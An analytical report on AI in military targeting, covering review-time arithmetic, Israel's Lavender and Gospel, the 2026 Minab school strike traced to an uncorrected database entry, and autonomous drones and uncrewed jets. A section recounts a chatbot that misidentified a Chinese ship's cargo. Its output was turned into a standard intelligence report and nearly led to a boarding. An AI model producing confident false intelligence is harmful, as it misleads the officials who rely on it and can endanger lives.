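Reviewing 1,000 targets at 30 minutes each takes 500 hours. To finish in a day, a force needs about 21 people working nonstop, or 63 working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person can review the whole list in about five and a half hours. The table adds the two extremes that the Post reported for Israel and shows roughly what a reviewer could do in each case.

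| Time per target | People needed without pause | What the review could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.23 | Hear a voice or look at one labelled picture |
| 3 minutes | 2.1 | Read the summary, see how old the evidence is and check the no-strike list |
| 30 minutes | 21 | Compare old and new images, open the original reports and look for a second source |
| 5 hours | 208 | Trace a person's identity and phone separately, watch the building and consult another analyst |

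In twenty seconds, a reviewer can notice something clearly wrong, such as a child's voice on a militant's phone, but cannot find out whether the phone has changed hands. Three minutes may be enough to see that the latest picture is ten years old, but not to get a new one. With half an hour, the reviewer might discover that a building's use has changed. This matters because outdated data was the likely cause of the first-day strike on a school in Minab, according to Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*.

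The first-day total does not show how long American reviewers took, because planners had built up target lists before the war and could have examined many of the 1,000 targets weeks earlier. Sylvia told Harding that he expected the United States to allow more than 20 seconds of human involvement, but he said this 11 days into the war and gave no measurement. Early reviews can become outdated, since a house that was empty in January may be full in March. A final check just before the strike would need to cover only what could have changed.

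Adding analysts does not help much if the same senior person must approve every target. A commander who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have about 86 seconds for each. The commander could delegate most approvals, or approve targets in batches and rely on the staff's work. With batch approval, the commander's signature means that the staff followed a procedure, and whoever checked each target makes the real decision on it.

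The US and Israeli militaries appear to have had enough staff for careful review. Sixty-three reviewers are few compared with the 2,000 people whom Maven reportedly made unnecessary. If only 100 of the 300 soldiers in Israel's target centre had spent eight hours a day vetting people marked by Lavender, they could have spent about 18 minutes on each of 37,000 people in two weeks. They also had buildings to vet, so the real figure would have been lower, but only a very large number of buildings would have reduced it to 20 seconds. One intelligence officer defended the short checks to +972 by saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, which is a judgement about priorities more than a shortage of hours.

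### Whether volume erodes restraint

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that even perfect review might not prevent a large increase in destruction. The laws of war don't oblige a force to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. Software that finds targets faster removes this last limit and brings armies closer to the maximum destruction the law allows.

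Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If each strike kills one civilian, and that is not excessive for the military advantage gained, every strike passes the legal test of proportionality, even though civilian deaths rise from 100 to 18,250 a year. The test applies to one attack at a time, so no reviewer would be asked to approve the total number of deaths.

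Shereshevsky's argument is theoretical, but some evidence from Gaza supports it. +972 Magazine's sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets after at most a few weeks of striking 100 to 200 a day. In 2023 the Gospel kept the target list full, and the supply of munitions became the limit instead. One of the magazine's sources said the bombing of junior militants stopped mainly because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah.

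Supporters of the technology reply that faster analysis can make attacks more careful. The Israeli military told the Post that its tools had reduced civilian harm and made a human-led process more accurate. In RUSI's description, software could combine several kinds of evidence about a target, then show a planner how many civilians each choice of bomb and time would endanger. The planner might then choose a smaller bomb, wait until the street was empty or cancel the strike.

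B. offered a different defence, saying that after 7 October he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Grief and anger probably distort an analyst's judgement of who is a militant. But officers in the same state of mind set the cut-off and the civilian limits, and B. himself called the atmosphere in those weeks vindictive.

Whether faster analysis leads to more care depends on how a force uses the time it saves. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Suppose an analyst spends 100 hours on one target, 97 of them collecting data. If software cuts those 97 hours to seven, the analyst can spend 93 hours on analysis instead of three. Or the analyst can process ten targets in the same 100 hours and still spend only three hours analysing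 each.

A force can also improve its accuracy and still make more mistakes if it attacks more targets. A force that attacks 100 targets with a 10% error rate makes 10 mistakes. If better software cuts the rate to 3% but the force attacks 1,000 targets, it makes 30. Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel policy institute in Washington, told the Post that finding and removing enemy capabilities faster would shorten a war and reduce casualties. That could offset the extra mistakes, although Israel was still fighting in Gaza 14 months after it began using the Gospel at this scale.

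Shereshevsky and Shany consider stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software. One rule would presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed numerical limit, and another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. Officers might also come to treat every strike below a fixed limit as approved, as they reportedly did under the Israeli limits.

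How much the software added to the destruction is uncertain. In the first five days of the Gaza war, half of the 2,687 targets Israel bombed were what its army calls "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings. A former intelligence official told +972 that Hamas had some presence in every building in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to make a high-rise a target could find a way. An army with that policy would not need AI to find high-rises, but without it would have had more trouble finding the homes of tens of thousands of junior militants, whom Israel had not routinely tracked before the war.

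## The Minab school strike and the false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike resulted from a years-old mistake that was not corrected during fast planning. That spring, a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, software made the error look like ordinary intelligence, and American forces prepared to board the ship.

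### The strike and the dead

By late September the US military had not officially acknowledged carrying out the Minab strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had testified only that it "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).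 Most of the evidence about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

Published death tolls range from about 150 to 175. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* put the toll at 150 or more and said the United Nations had not confirmed a number. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave at least 175. According to EconoTimes, a UN mission later reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission's figure is probably the best one because it came later and from an investigating body. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of at least 123 children among the dead.

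### A record that nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports, based on Bloomberg's account, that US databases still listed the site as a Guards facility long after it had become a school. The table gives the main events and the kind of evidence for each.

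| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base | Commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings were visible | A satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst noted the changes in a separate intelligence tool | Press accounts of the inquiry |
| Before the war | Central Command reviewed its targets | Press accounts of the inquiry |
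| 28 February 2026 | At least one Tomahawk missile hit the school | Preliminary US findings, reported by the press |

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note had no effect because the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop its targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody changed its entry.

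That official database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

Even a slow rate of change makes such a list unreliable. Suppose that 1% of the listed sites stop being military each year and nobody updates their entries. After seven years,

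1 − 0.99⁷ = 6.8%

of the entries are wrong, or 68 in a list of 1,000. After 20 years the figure is 18%.

Repeated reviews could not help if every reviewer relied on the same database entry, just as agreement between the Patriot batteries meant little if the same interference affected both radars.

The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, according to The Decoder. That dates it to about 2019, after the walls had gone up and the playground markings had appeared, which weakens old imagery as an explanation. Barracks have football pitches too, so the pitch alone didn't prove that the building was a school, but together with the walls and entrances it was a good reason to look the place up.

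Accounts differ on what the planners meant to hit. Gizmodo describes an attempt to hit a nearby base, and Erfan thinks the intended target was a naval base opposite the school. But an outdated database entry explains the strike only if the planners chose the school building itself or a compound they thought still included it, because a correct entry would not have prevented a missile aimed at the base from missing.

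### How much each reported failure mattered

In September, Bloomberg reported that the unreleased Pentagon inquiry had identified several failures. Chennamkulath lists outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan, whose newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, adds cuts to staff who work on protecting civilians.

Correcting the record would probably have been enough to prevent the strike. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that, according to military experts, a site identified as a school would have been taken off the target list. Each of the other failures removed a chance to find the error in the record.

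One such chance was target vetting, an optional procedure that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. If it did, and the school still passed as a valid target, making vetting compulsory would achieve little unless vetters also checked sources outside the database.

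Lack of time is only a partial explanation. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, an order for an extensive assault in late February left staff much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. But the site had been on file for years, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. If an online search takes five minutes, searching for 1,000 sites would take about 83 hours, or roughly a day's work for ten people. Central Command could have done these searches before the order came.

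The staffing cuts made such a search less likely. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have had about 14 minutes for each. That would have been enough time for the search, but it's impossible to know whether the old team would have picked out this site.

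Reliance on Maven is harder to assess. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, these staff relied on a check that didn't exist and treated a missing signal as evidence, as the *Gettysburg*'s crew did when they didn't know their IFF was faulty.

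Under the narrow definition of automation bias, staff were biased only if they had time to look up the school and trusted Maven instead. Whoever set the schedule is responsible for the staff who did not have time.

### Whether to blame people or AI

Within days, people suspected that AI had played a part in the strike. Reports had already linked Claude to the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon was publicly quarrelling with Anthropic. Some of the early evidence was weak. Defense One cites a local news site, Week in Worcester, which had quoted a Pentagon logistics programmer on the growing use of a Claude-based system. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress then asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how much the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran.

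Albergotti, writing for Semafor in March, concluded that people were to blame. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, most of them unnamed. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list that the military had compiled over decades and its lawyers could examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. At that time AI mostly helped identify unknown or moving targets. A wider search by AI might have found the school.

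Much of this describes how the US military normally works, so it is weaker evidence of what happened at Minab. Reviewers who notice something odd can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but Albergotti's sources could not tell whether anyone had done so in this case.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) also holds the institution responsible. She compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. The 2015 strike came two years before Project Maven began, so such mistakes don't require AI.

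Bloomberg's September account is more compatible with the March one than the headlines suggest. Under a headline about the Pentagon blaming AI, Erfan's article describes three failures that compounded one another. People left an error in the record, and others later relied on software to catch it.

Accounts differ on how the school became a target. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, while Albergotti's sources say it was already on a target list. Both could be right if Maven took the site from the list and recommended it. In that case, the software repeated an old human error, but an officer could easily have mistaken the recommendation for a new assessment.

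The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is likely, but it is weak evidence that the decision was sound, since that person was probably relying on the same wrong entry.

Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects has little bearing on this case, because the building did not move and its label came from the database. Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times put that accuracy below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, but even a perfect image-recognition model would have helped only if someone had used it to question the label.

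### Adding AI to check the records

The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information to the process and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

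This kind of check would probably have flagged the school, because the evidence was public. Erfan argues that Palantir was in effect fixing the gap that had contributed to the strike. The new safety feature suggests that the check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the old product was defective.

However, Maven cannot correct the official database. If a planner drops a target after a warning, the wrong entry remains for the next planner and for anyone who uses the database without Maven. The analyst's 2019 note was also correct but stored in the wrong place. A more lasting fix would be to connect the databases and make someone responsible for correcting the entry.

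The benefit also depends on how reviewers respond to the new check. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong and that reviewers working alone find 60% of the errors, so 4 remain. The table shows what could happen when software searches for errors before they do. All the figures are invented.

| Share of errors the software finds | Share of the rest that reviewers find | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|
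| No software | 60% | 4 |
| 70% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 70% | 10% | 2.7 |
| 30% | 10% | 6.3 |

If reviewers become careless, good software is still worth having, but poor software is worse than none. The military could find out which case applies by planting known errors in practice target lists and counting how many get through.

False warnings are another problem. If the software also flags 5% of the 990 correct targets, reviewers have about 50 needless warnings to investigate. At half an hour each, that takes 25 hours, and hurried staff might start dismissing warnings. An enemy could cause more false warnings by listing a barracks online as a school. This is a reason to have a person investigate each warning, and Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not remove targets by itself.

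Such work needs experienced people. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If so, the Pentagon is using software to make up for a shortage of the specialists needed to judge its warnings.

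### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes a different mistake, in an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains that the false report began when a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

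Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN at length, including how many sources supported each detail. Four people described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped generate it, and discovered the error.

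The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with this discovery, but CNN credits officials who examined the analyst's work. In CNN's account, the analyst who used the chatbot had not caught its mistake.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that source's opinion, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. All four sources were anonymous, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

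CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the chatbot's conclusion as made up, but the chatbot might instead have misread something ambiguous, such as an industrial pump with both civilian and nuclear uses. An analyst who knew about pumps might have spotted a misreading like that without rechecking the manifest.

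The report's standard format probably helped the error spread. When analysts wrote these reports by hand, a complete and orderly one was some evidence that a person had worked through the material. A chatbot can put a wrong answer into the same format in seconds. Readers may also have mistaken the mix of public and classified sources for two separate confirmations, although a single program had drawn one conclusion from both.

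Research on chatbot users makes the analyst's failure to notice less surprising. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes work at Wharton, the American business school, in which people spent less and less time checking a language model's results and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's usual manner made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Trained analysts may behave differently, but they too are tempted to save time.

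CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, and that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aims to give AI models to three million civilian and military personnel. If 1% of them each wrote one AI-assisted report a week, and one report in 1,000 contained a serious mistake, the military would produce 30 seriously mistaken reports a week.

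### Why one mistake was easier to catch

Oliverio reports that two days before CNN's story appeared, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Minab strike supports that view if a person approved it, as Petraeus believes. The ship case is more complicated because people did prevent the boarding. Commanders had already accepted the report and begun preparations, and they stopped only after somebody examined the evidence behind it.

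Officials had an easier task in the ship case because they were dealing with one vessel, whereas the school was among more than 1,000 sites struck in a day. A report of nuclear components on a Chinese ship would also attract attention at any headquarters, while a Guards compound was an ordinary target in a war with Iran. Officials may therefore be more likely to catch dramatic errors. If a chatbot mistook a grocery warehouse for an ammunition depot, a busy reviewer would have much less reason to look again.

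Both decisions allowed more time than the seconds available to a ship under missile attack. The school was at a fixed site. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers only 28 kilometres in an hour, so an hour of checking would normally make little difference. There might have been a deadline if the ship was about to reach port, but CNN did not specify its destination.

The two mistakes also call for different checks. For the ship, officials could check the chatbot's conclusion against the intelligence it had used and see that it was wrong. A rule requiring analysts to mark AI-generated claims and link each one to its source would make that easier. At Minab, the same rule would have led a reviewer to the official database, which still listed the school as a military site. That reviewer needed a recent picture or a public listing. A recent picture would have been much less useful for the ship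 because it would have shown the deck, not the cargo.

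## Handing over whole aircraft, ships and drones

Some developers want software to control a whole platform (an aircraft, ship or vehicle that carries sensors and weapons) and choose what it attacks. When officials found the mistake about the Chinese ship, they could still recall the people who were about to board it, but nobody can recall a drone that has lost its radio link. Its designers therefore have to decide beforehand what it will do next.

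The argument for doing so usually has five premises:

1. The side that acts faster wins.
2. A person adds delay.
3. Jamming cuts the link between the platform and that person.
4. One operator cannot steer many machines.
5. Rivals will hand over their platforms anyway.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) gives several of these premises as reasons why both Russia and Ukraine want AI drones. Each premise is partly true, but they all support limited uses of software much better than a full handover. Software can fly a drone, or steer it into a target that a person picked, without choosing any targets itself.

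### Speed and delay

Deciding quickly matters most when the delay is long compared with the time a weapon takes to arrive. Suppose two uncrewed jets detect each other 40 kilometres apart, and both carry missiles that average 1,000 metres a second. One fires after 2 seconds, and the other waits for a person and fires after 10. Each missile takes roughly 40 seconds to arrive, so the second jet can still fire well before the first missile reaches it, though it has less time to turn away. If two gun turrets faced each other 800 metres apart, a bullet would take about a second, and the same eight-second delay would probably decide the fight. Defence against fast anti-ship missiles is more like the turrets, because it allows 15 seconds or less for a decision.

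Much of the speed that software adds comes from steering, which it can do without choosing the target. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes interceptor drones, which chase Russia's Shahed attack drones, as one of the most promising uses of AI. Software can follow a manoeuvring Shahed without the lag of a radio link, and can correct for gusts that a remote operator doesn't feel.

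Human approval adds delay, but it may take only a small part of the total time needed for an attack. benborges.xyz (2025), a blog relaying the German newspaper Bild, describes the screen that operators in Ukraine's Azov corps use. The software draws green boxes around possible targets and purple ones around those it has recognised, and a box turns red when the operator approves an attack with the cursor. Suppose that finding a target takes 60 seconds, identifying it 15, approving the attack 3 and flying to the target 20. Removing the approval would cut the total only from 98 seconds to 95.

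An operator who approves a strike in three seconds has little time to think. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) explains that British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser judge whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser judge whether it is a good idea. Nobody can make either judgement in three seconds, although an operator might notice that the vehicle marked on the screen is an ambulance.

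### Jamming, large numbers and rivals

Jamming is the strongest argument for autonomy in Ukraine, but much of that argument concerns navigation. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that the drones can compare the ground below them with stored images, so they depend less on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. This helps a drone reach its destination, which a person can choose before launch.

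If jamming starts after the pilot has picked a target, onboard software can finish the attack. The drone has to choose its own target, or give up, only if the link fails before anyone has seen one. Some drones avoid this problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. A Ukrainian drone pilot told Euromaidan Press that he expected these drones to become more common.

The Kyiv Independent describes another alternative, tested in western Ukraine. A reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it recovered without help. With this method, a drone could fly 100 kilometres or more to attack a target that a person had chosen. The method would work less well if the car had driven away.

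The shortage of operators is also real. Ukraine has roughly one soldier for every three Russian ones, and the drone developer Yaroslav Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy could multiply its small attack drones "by a factor of 100". But flying a drone takes far more of a person's time than approving its target. Suppose that 100 drones fly themselves and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. One person would have six seconds for each request, while five people would have 30 seconds. The force would need 95 fewer people than if each drone had its own pilot, and someone would still have half a minute to check each target. Five people might fall behind, however, if requests arrived in bursts.

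A state has reason to copy a rival's decision to delegate only if delegation works. If one side's drones often pick the wrong targets, the other gains little by building drones that do the same, and may gain more from automatic defences against them. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako argues that once one state makes autonomous strikes normal, pressure to follow will build even on states that would rather keep people in the decision. His forecast is plausible, but it doesn't show that those states would be right to give in.

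| Premise | Support for automatic flight and steering | Support for automatic choice of targets |
|---|---|---|
| The faster side wins | Strong | Strong at very short range and in missile defence, otherwise weak |
| A person adds delay | Strong | Weak if approval takes a few seconds |
| Jamming cuts the link | Strong | Only for targets that nobody found before the link failed |
| One operator cannot steer many machines | Strong | Only if requests arrive faster than the staff can judge them |
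| Rivals will delegate anyway | None by itself | None by itself |

### Terminal guidance on Ukrainian and Russian drones

Terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight, is fairly standard on the small Ukrainian attack drones that pilots fly by live video. The pilot clicks on a soldier, a bunker or a vehicle while the video link works, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming then cuts the link. The software carries out the pilot's decision without making one itself, as Summers says of older "fire-and-forget" weapons.

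Azhnyuk's company sells guidance modules for about $70. He told the Kyiv Independent that, in one brigade's preliminary results, the modules had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 20% to 80%. At those rates, hitting eight targets would take about 10 drones instead of 40. The figures come from the seller, and a pilot in another brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly. But even a much smaller gain would be valuable, and pilots could still choose the targets.

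It is harder to tell who chooses the target on long-range drones. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) includes a Ukrainian ministry's description of software that analyses the video near the end of the flight, marks an object once it recognises a valid target, and guides the drone into a dive. But the Kyiv Independent reported that Ukraine would not let its long-range drones select targets any time soon, because they spend so long flying over Russian cities. Both could be true if a planner chooses an airfield and the software picks one of the aircraft parked there.

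At least one Ukrainian unit has reportedly gone further, using ten quadcopters that searched for and attacked Russian soldiers without any radio link near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. The claim, made by the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, became public in June 2026. He said the drones flew three to five kilometres to a section of the front and then began to search, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication*. Operators later sent other drones to check the results, and Kokhanovskyy listed "a couple of soldiers and one truck" among the targets hit.

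This is weak evidence because Kokhanovskyy was not there, the drones sent back no video, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Something else could have hit the soldiers and the truck. If the account is right, a person still chose the area, and the drones attacked whatever they found in it. The chosen area is a preset condition like those on Aegis, but much cruder than a rule that also checks height, speed and IFF. Kokhanovskyy said nobody had used the method more widely. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, although officials have discussed relaxing the rule with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

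Ukrainian investigators think Russia is already using drones that choose their own targets. On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the investigators examined this wreck and several others, and believe they can prove that AI chose the final target. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the investigators found a small Nvidia computer with still-readable object-recognition code.

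The code is good evidence of what the drone could do, but by itself it doesn't rule out that a person picked the petrol station before launch or over a video link. The three people died because the drone hit a wall, so their deaths are at least as much evidence of poor flying as of a bad choice of target. Mako warns that autonomous weapons may leave investigators with little evidence such as operator logs or video. Here the investigators had the software, but only because the Russians had not encrypted it.

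### Combat aircraft that fly with piloted jets

The US Air Force calls its new uncrewed jets Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In July 2026 one of the two types, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired an inert air-to-air missile at a simulated target beyond line of sight (Air Force Times, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). In October an F-22 pilot controlled an aircraft of this type from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, 2026). The other type, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired its first missile on 30 November, according to Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026). The article also reports that both types are in production, that the Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032, and that Turkey and Australia have run similar tests.

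The November target was also digital, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). These tests could therefore show that the aircraft released a missile when an operator told it to, but not whether it would recognise an airliner.

The U.S. Air Force's release on the July test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same release, General Dale White says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if the pilot authorises one missile against one track and the software then carries out the firing sequence. If the parameters could cover any hostile aircraft in a sector for the next ten minutes,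 the pilot would be setting conditions in advance and the software would choose the target.

In the release, the Air Force also promises that an operator will keep control "at all times", but it doesn't explain what happens if an enemy jams the link. The aircraft could fly home, circle until the link returns, or complete an attack that the pilot had already authorised. It could not start a new attack without breaking the Air Force's promise. That would give an enemy a good reason to jam the link, and the Air Force a good reason to relax its promise during a war.

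### Uncrewed ships and groups of drones

Ukraine has attacked Russian warships in the Black Sea with small uncrewed boats. Operators ashore have mostly steered the boats by live video over a satellite link and chosen the targets themselves. The United States has experimented with larger vessels. In 2025 its defence research agency, DARPA, christened the *Defiant*, a 55-metre ship with no accommodation for a crew.

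A ship that loses its link can often wait for it to return, because other ships move slowly. An incoming missile leaves no time for that, so an uncrewed ship without a link must either fire automatically or risk being hit. But there is less to lose when nobody is on board. If losing an empty ship is only half as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft, the threshold for firing rises from the 20% of the earlier example to

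1 / (1 + 0.5) = 67%

Taking the crew off a ship weakens the case for letting it fire on doubtful evidence, unless it is protecting a crewed ship nearby.

Human approval is hardest to maintain with groups of drones. In a US exercise in 2021, one person supervised more than 100 air and ground robots, though without live weapons. Small Wars Journal reports that Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. If all 64 needed approval within a minute, one person would have less than a second for each. In practice, they would have to approve the whole group at once, as a captain might approve fire against a whole raid.

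| Platform | Who selects the target | Who approves the attack | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | The pilot, sometimes from boxes drawn by software | The pilot | The drone continues to a target already picked |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia | Software, according to Ukrainian investigators | Apparently nobody after launch | The software can continue the attack |
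| US uncrewed combat aircraft | Depends on the pilot's "parameters" | A human operator | Not made public |
| Ukrainian naval drones | Usually a remote operator | The same operator | The operator can no longer see or steer |
| Planned 64-drone interceptor battery | Probably software | A person at the last step | Not made public |

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November, which says the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. Each service will also set up its own component command,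 according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. The memo sets 31 December as the deadline for consulting Congress on the command's powers, but says Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation follows.

The command's approved mission is mostly about producing cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means that the enemy should lose more money in the fighting than the United States does. Other rules, chiefly the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, govern who approves an attack. The command could still affect who does, because its staff may come to see approvals as a bottleneck if Congress judges the command by the number of drones it fields.

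It could also improve supervision. The memo required the project's staff to give the services instructions on robotics careers by 4 December. Hawley had found that Patriot soldiers moved to other jobs before they became expert. A separate career might let drone operators stay long enough to learn when the software fails.

### Recognition errors and mistaken soldiers

Several Ukrainian developers want a person to make the final choice because they don't trust the recognition software. Andriy Chulyk, whose company makes drone guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that Tesla had worked on self-driving for ten years with colossal resources and still had no product people could be sure of. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said most of the video from Ukraine's drones came from cheap analogue cameras, so software trained on it could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian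 one, or a soldier from a civilian.

The Kyiv Independent also named computing power as a major barrier, because a small drone can't carry much of it. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia wreck suggests that this is becoming less of a limit. Better hardware won't necessarily solve Bondar's problem, though, since a soldier and a civilian in similar clothes may look the same even in a sharp picture.

Camouflage makes recognition harder. Russian forces have painted vivid stripes on military vehicles. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the stripes work because the vehicles no longer resemble the pictures used to train the software. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain the software on thousands of new pictures. The Ukrainian ministry says its system already tells real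 equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Missing a truck does little harm to anyone except the attacker, but retraining could endanger civilians if the software learns to treat stripes as a sign of a military vehicle.

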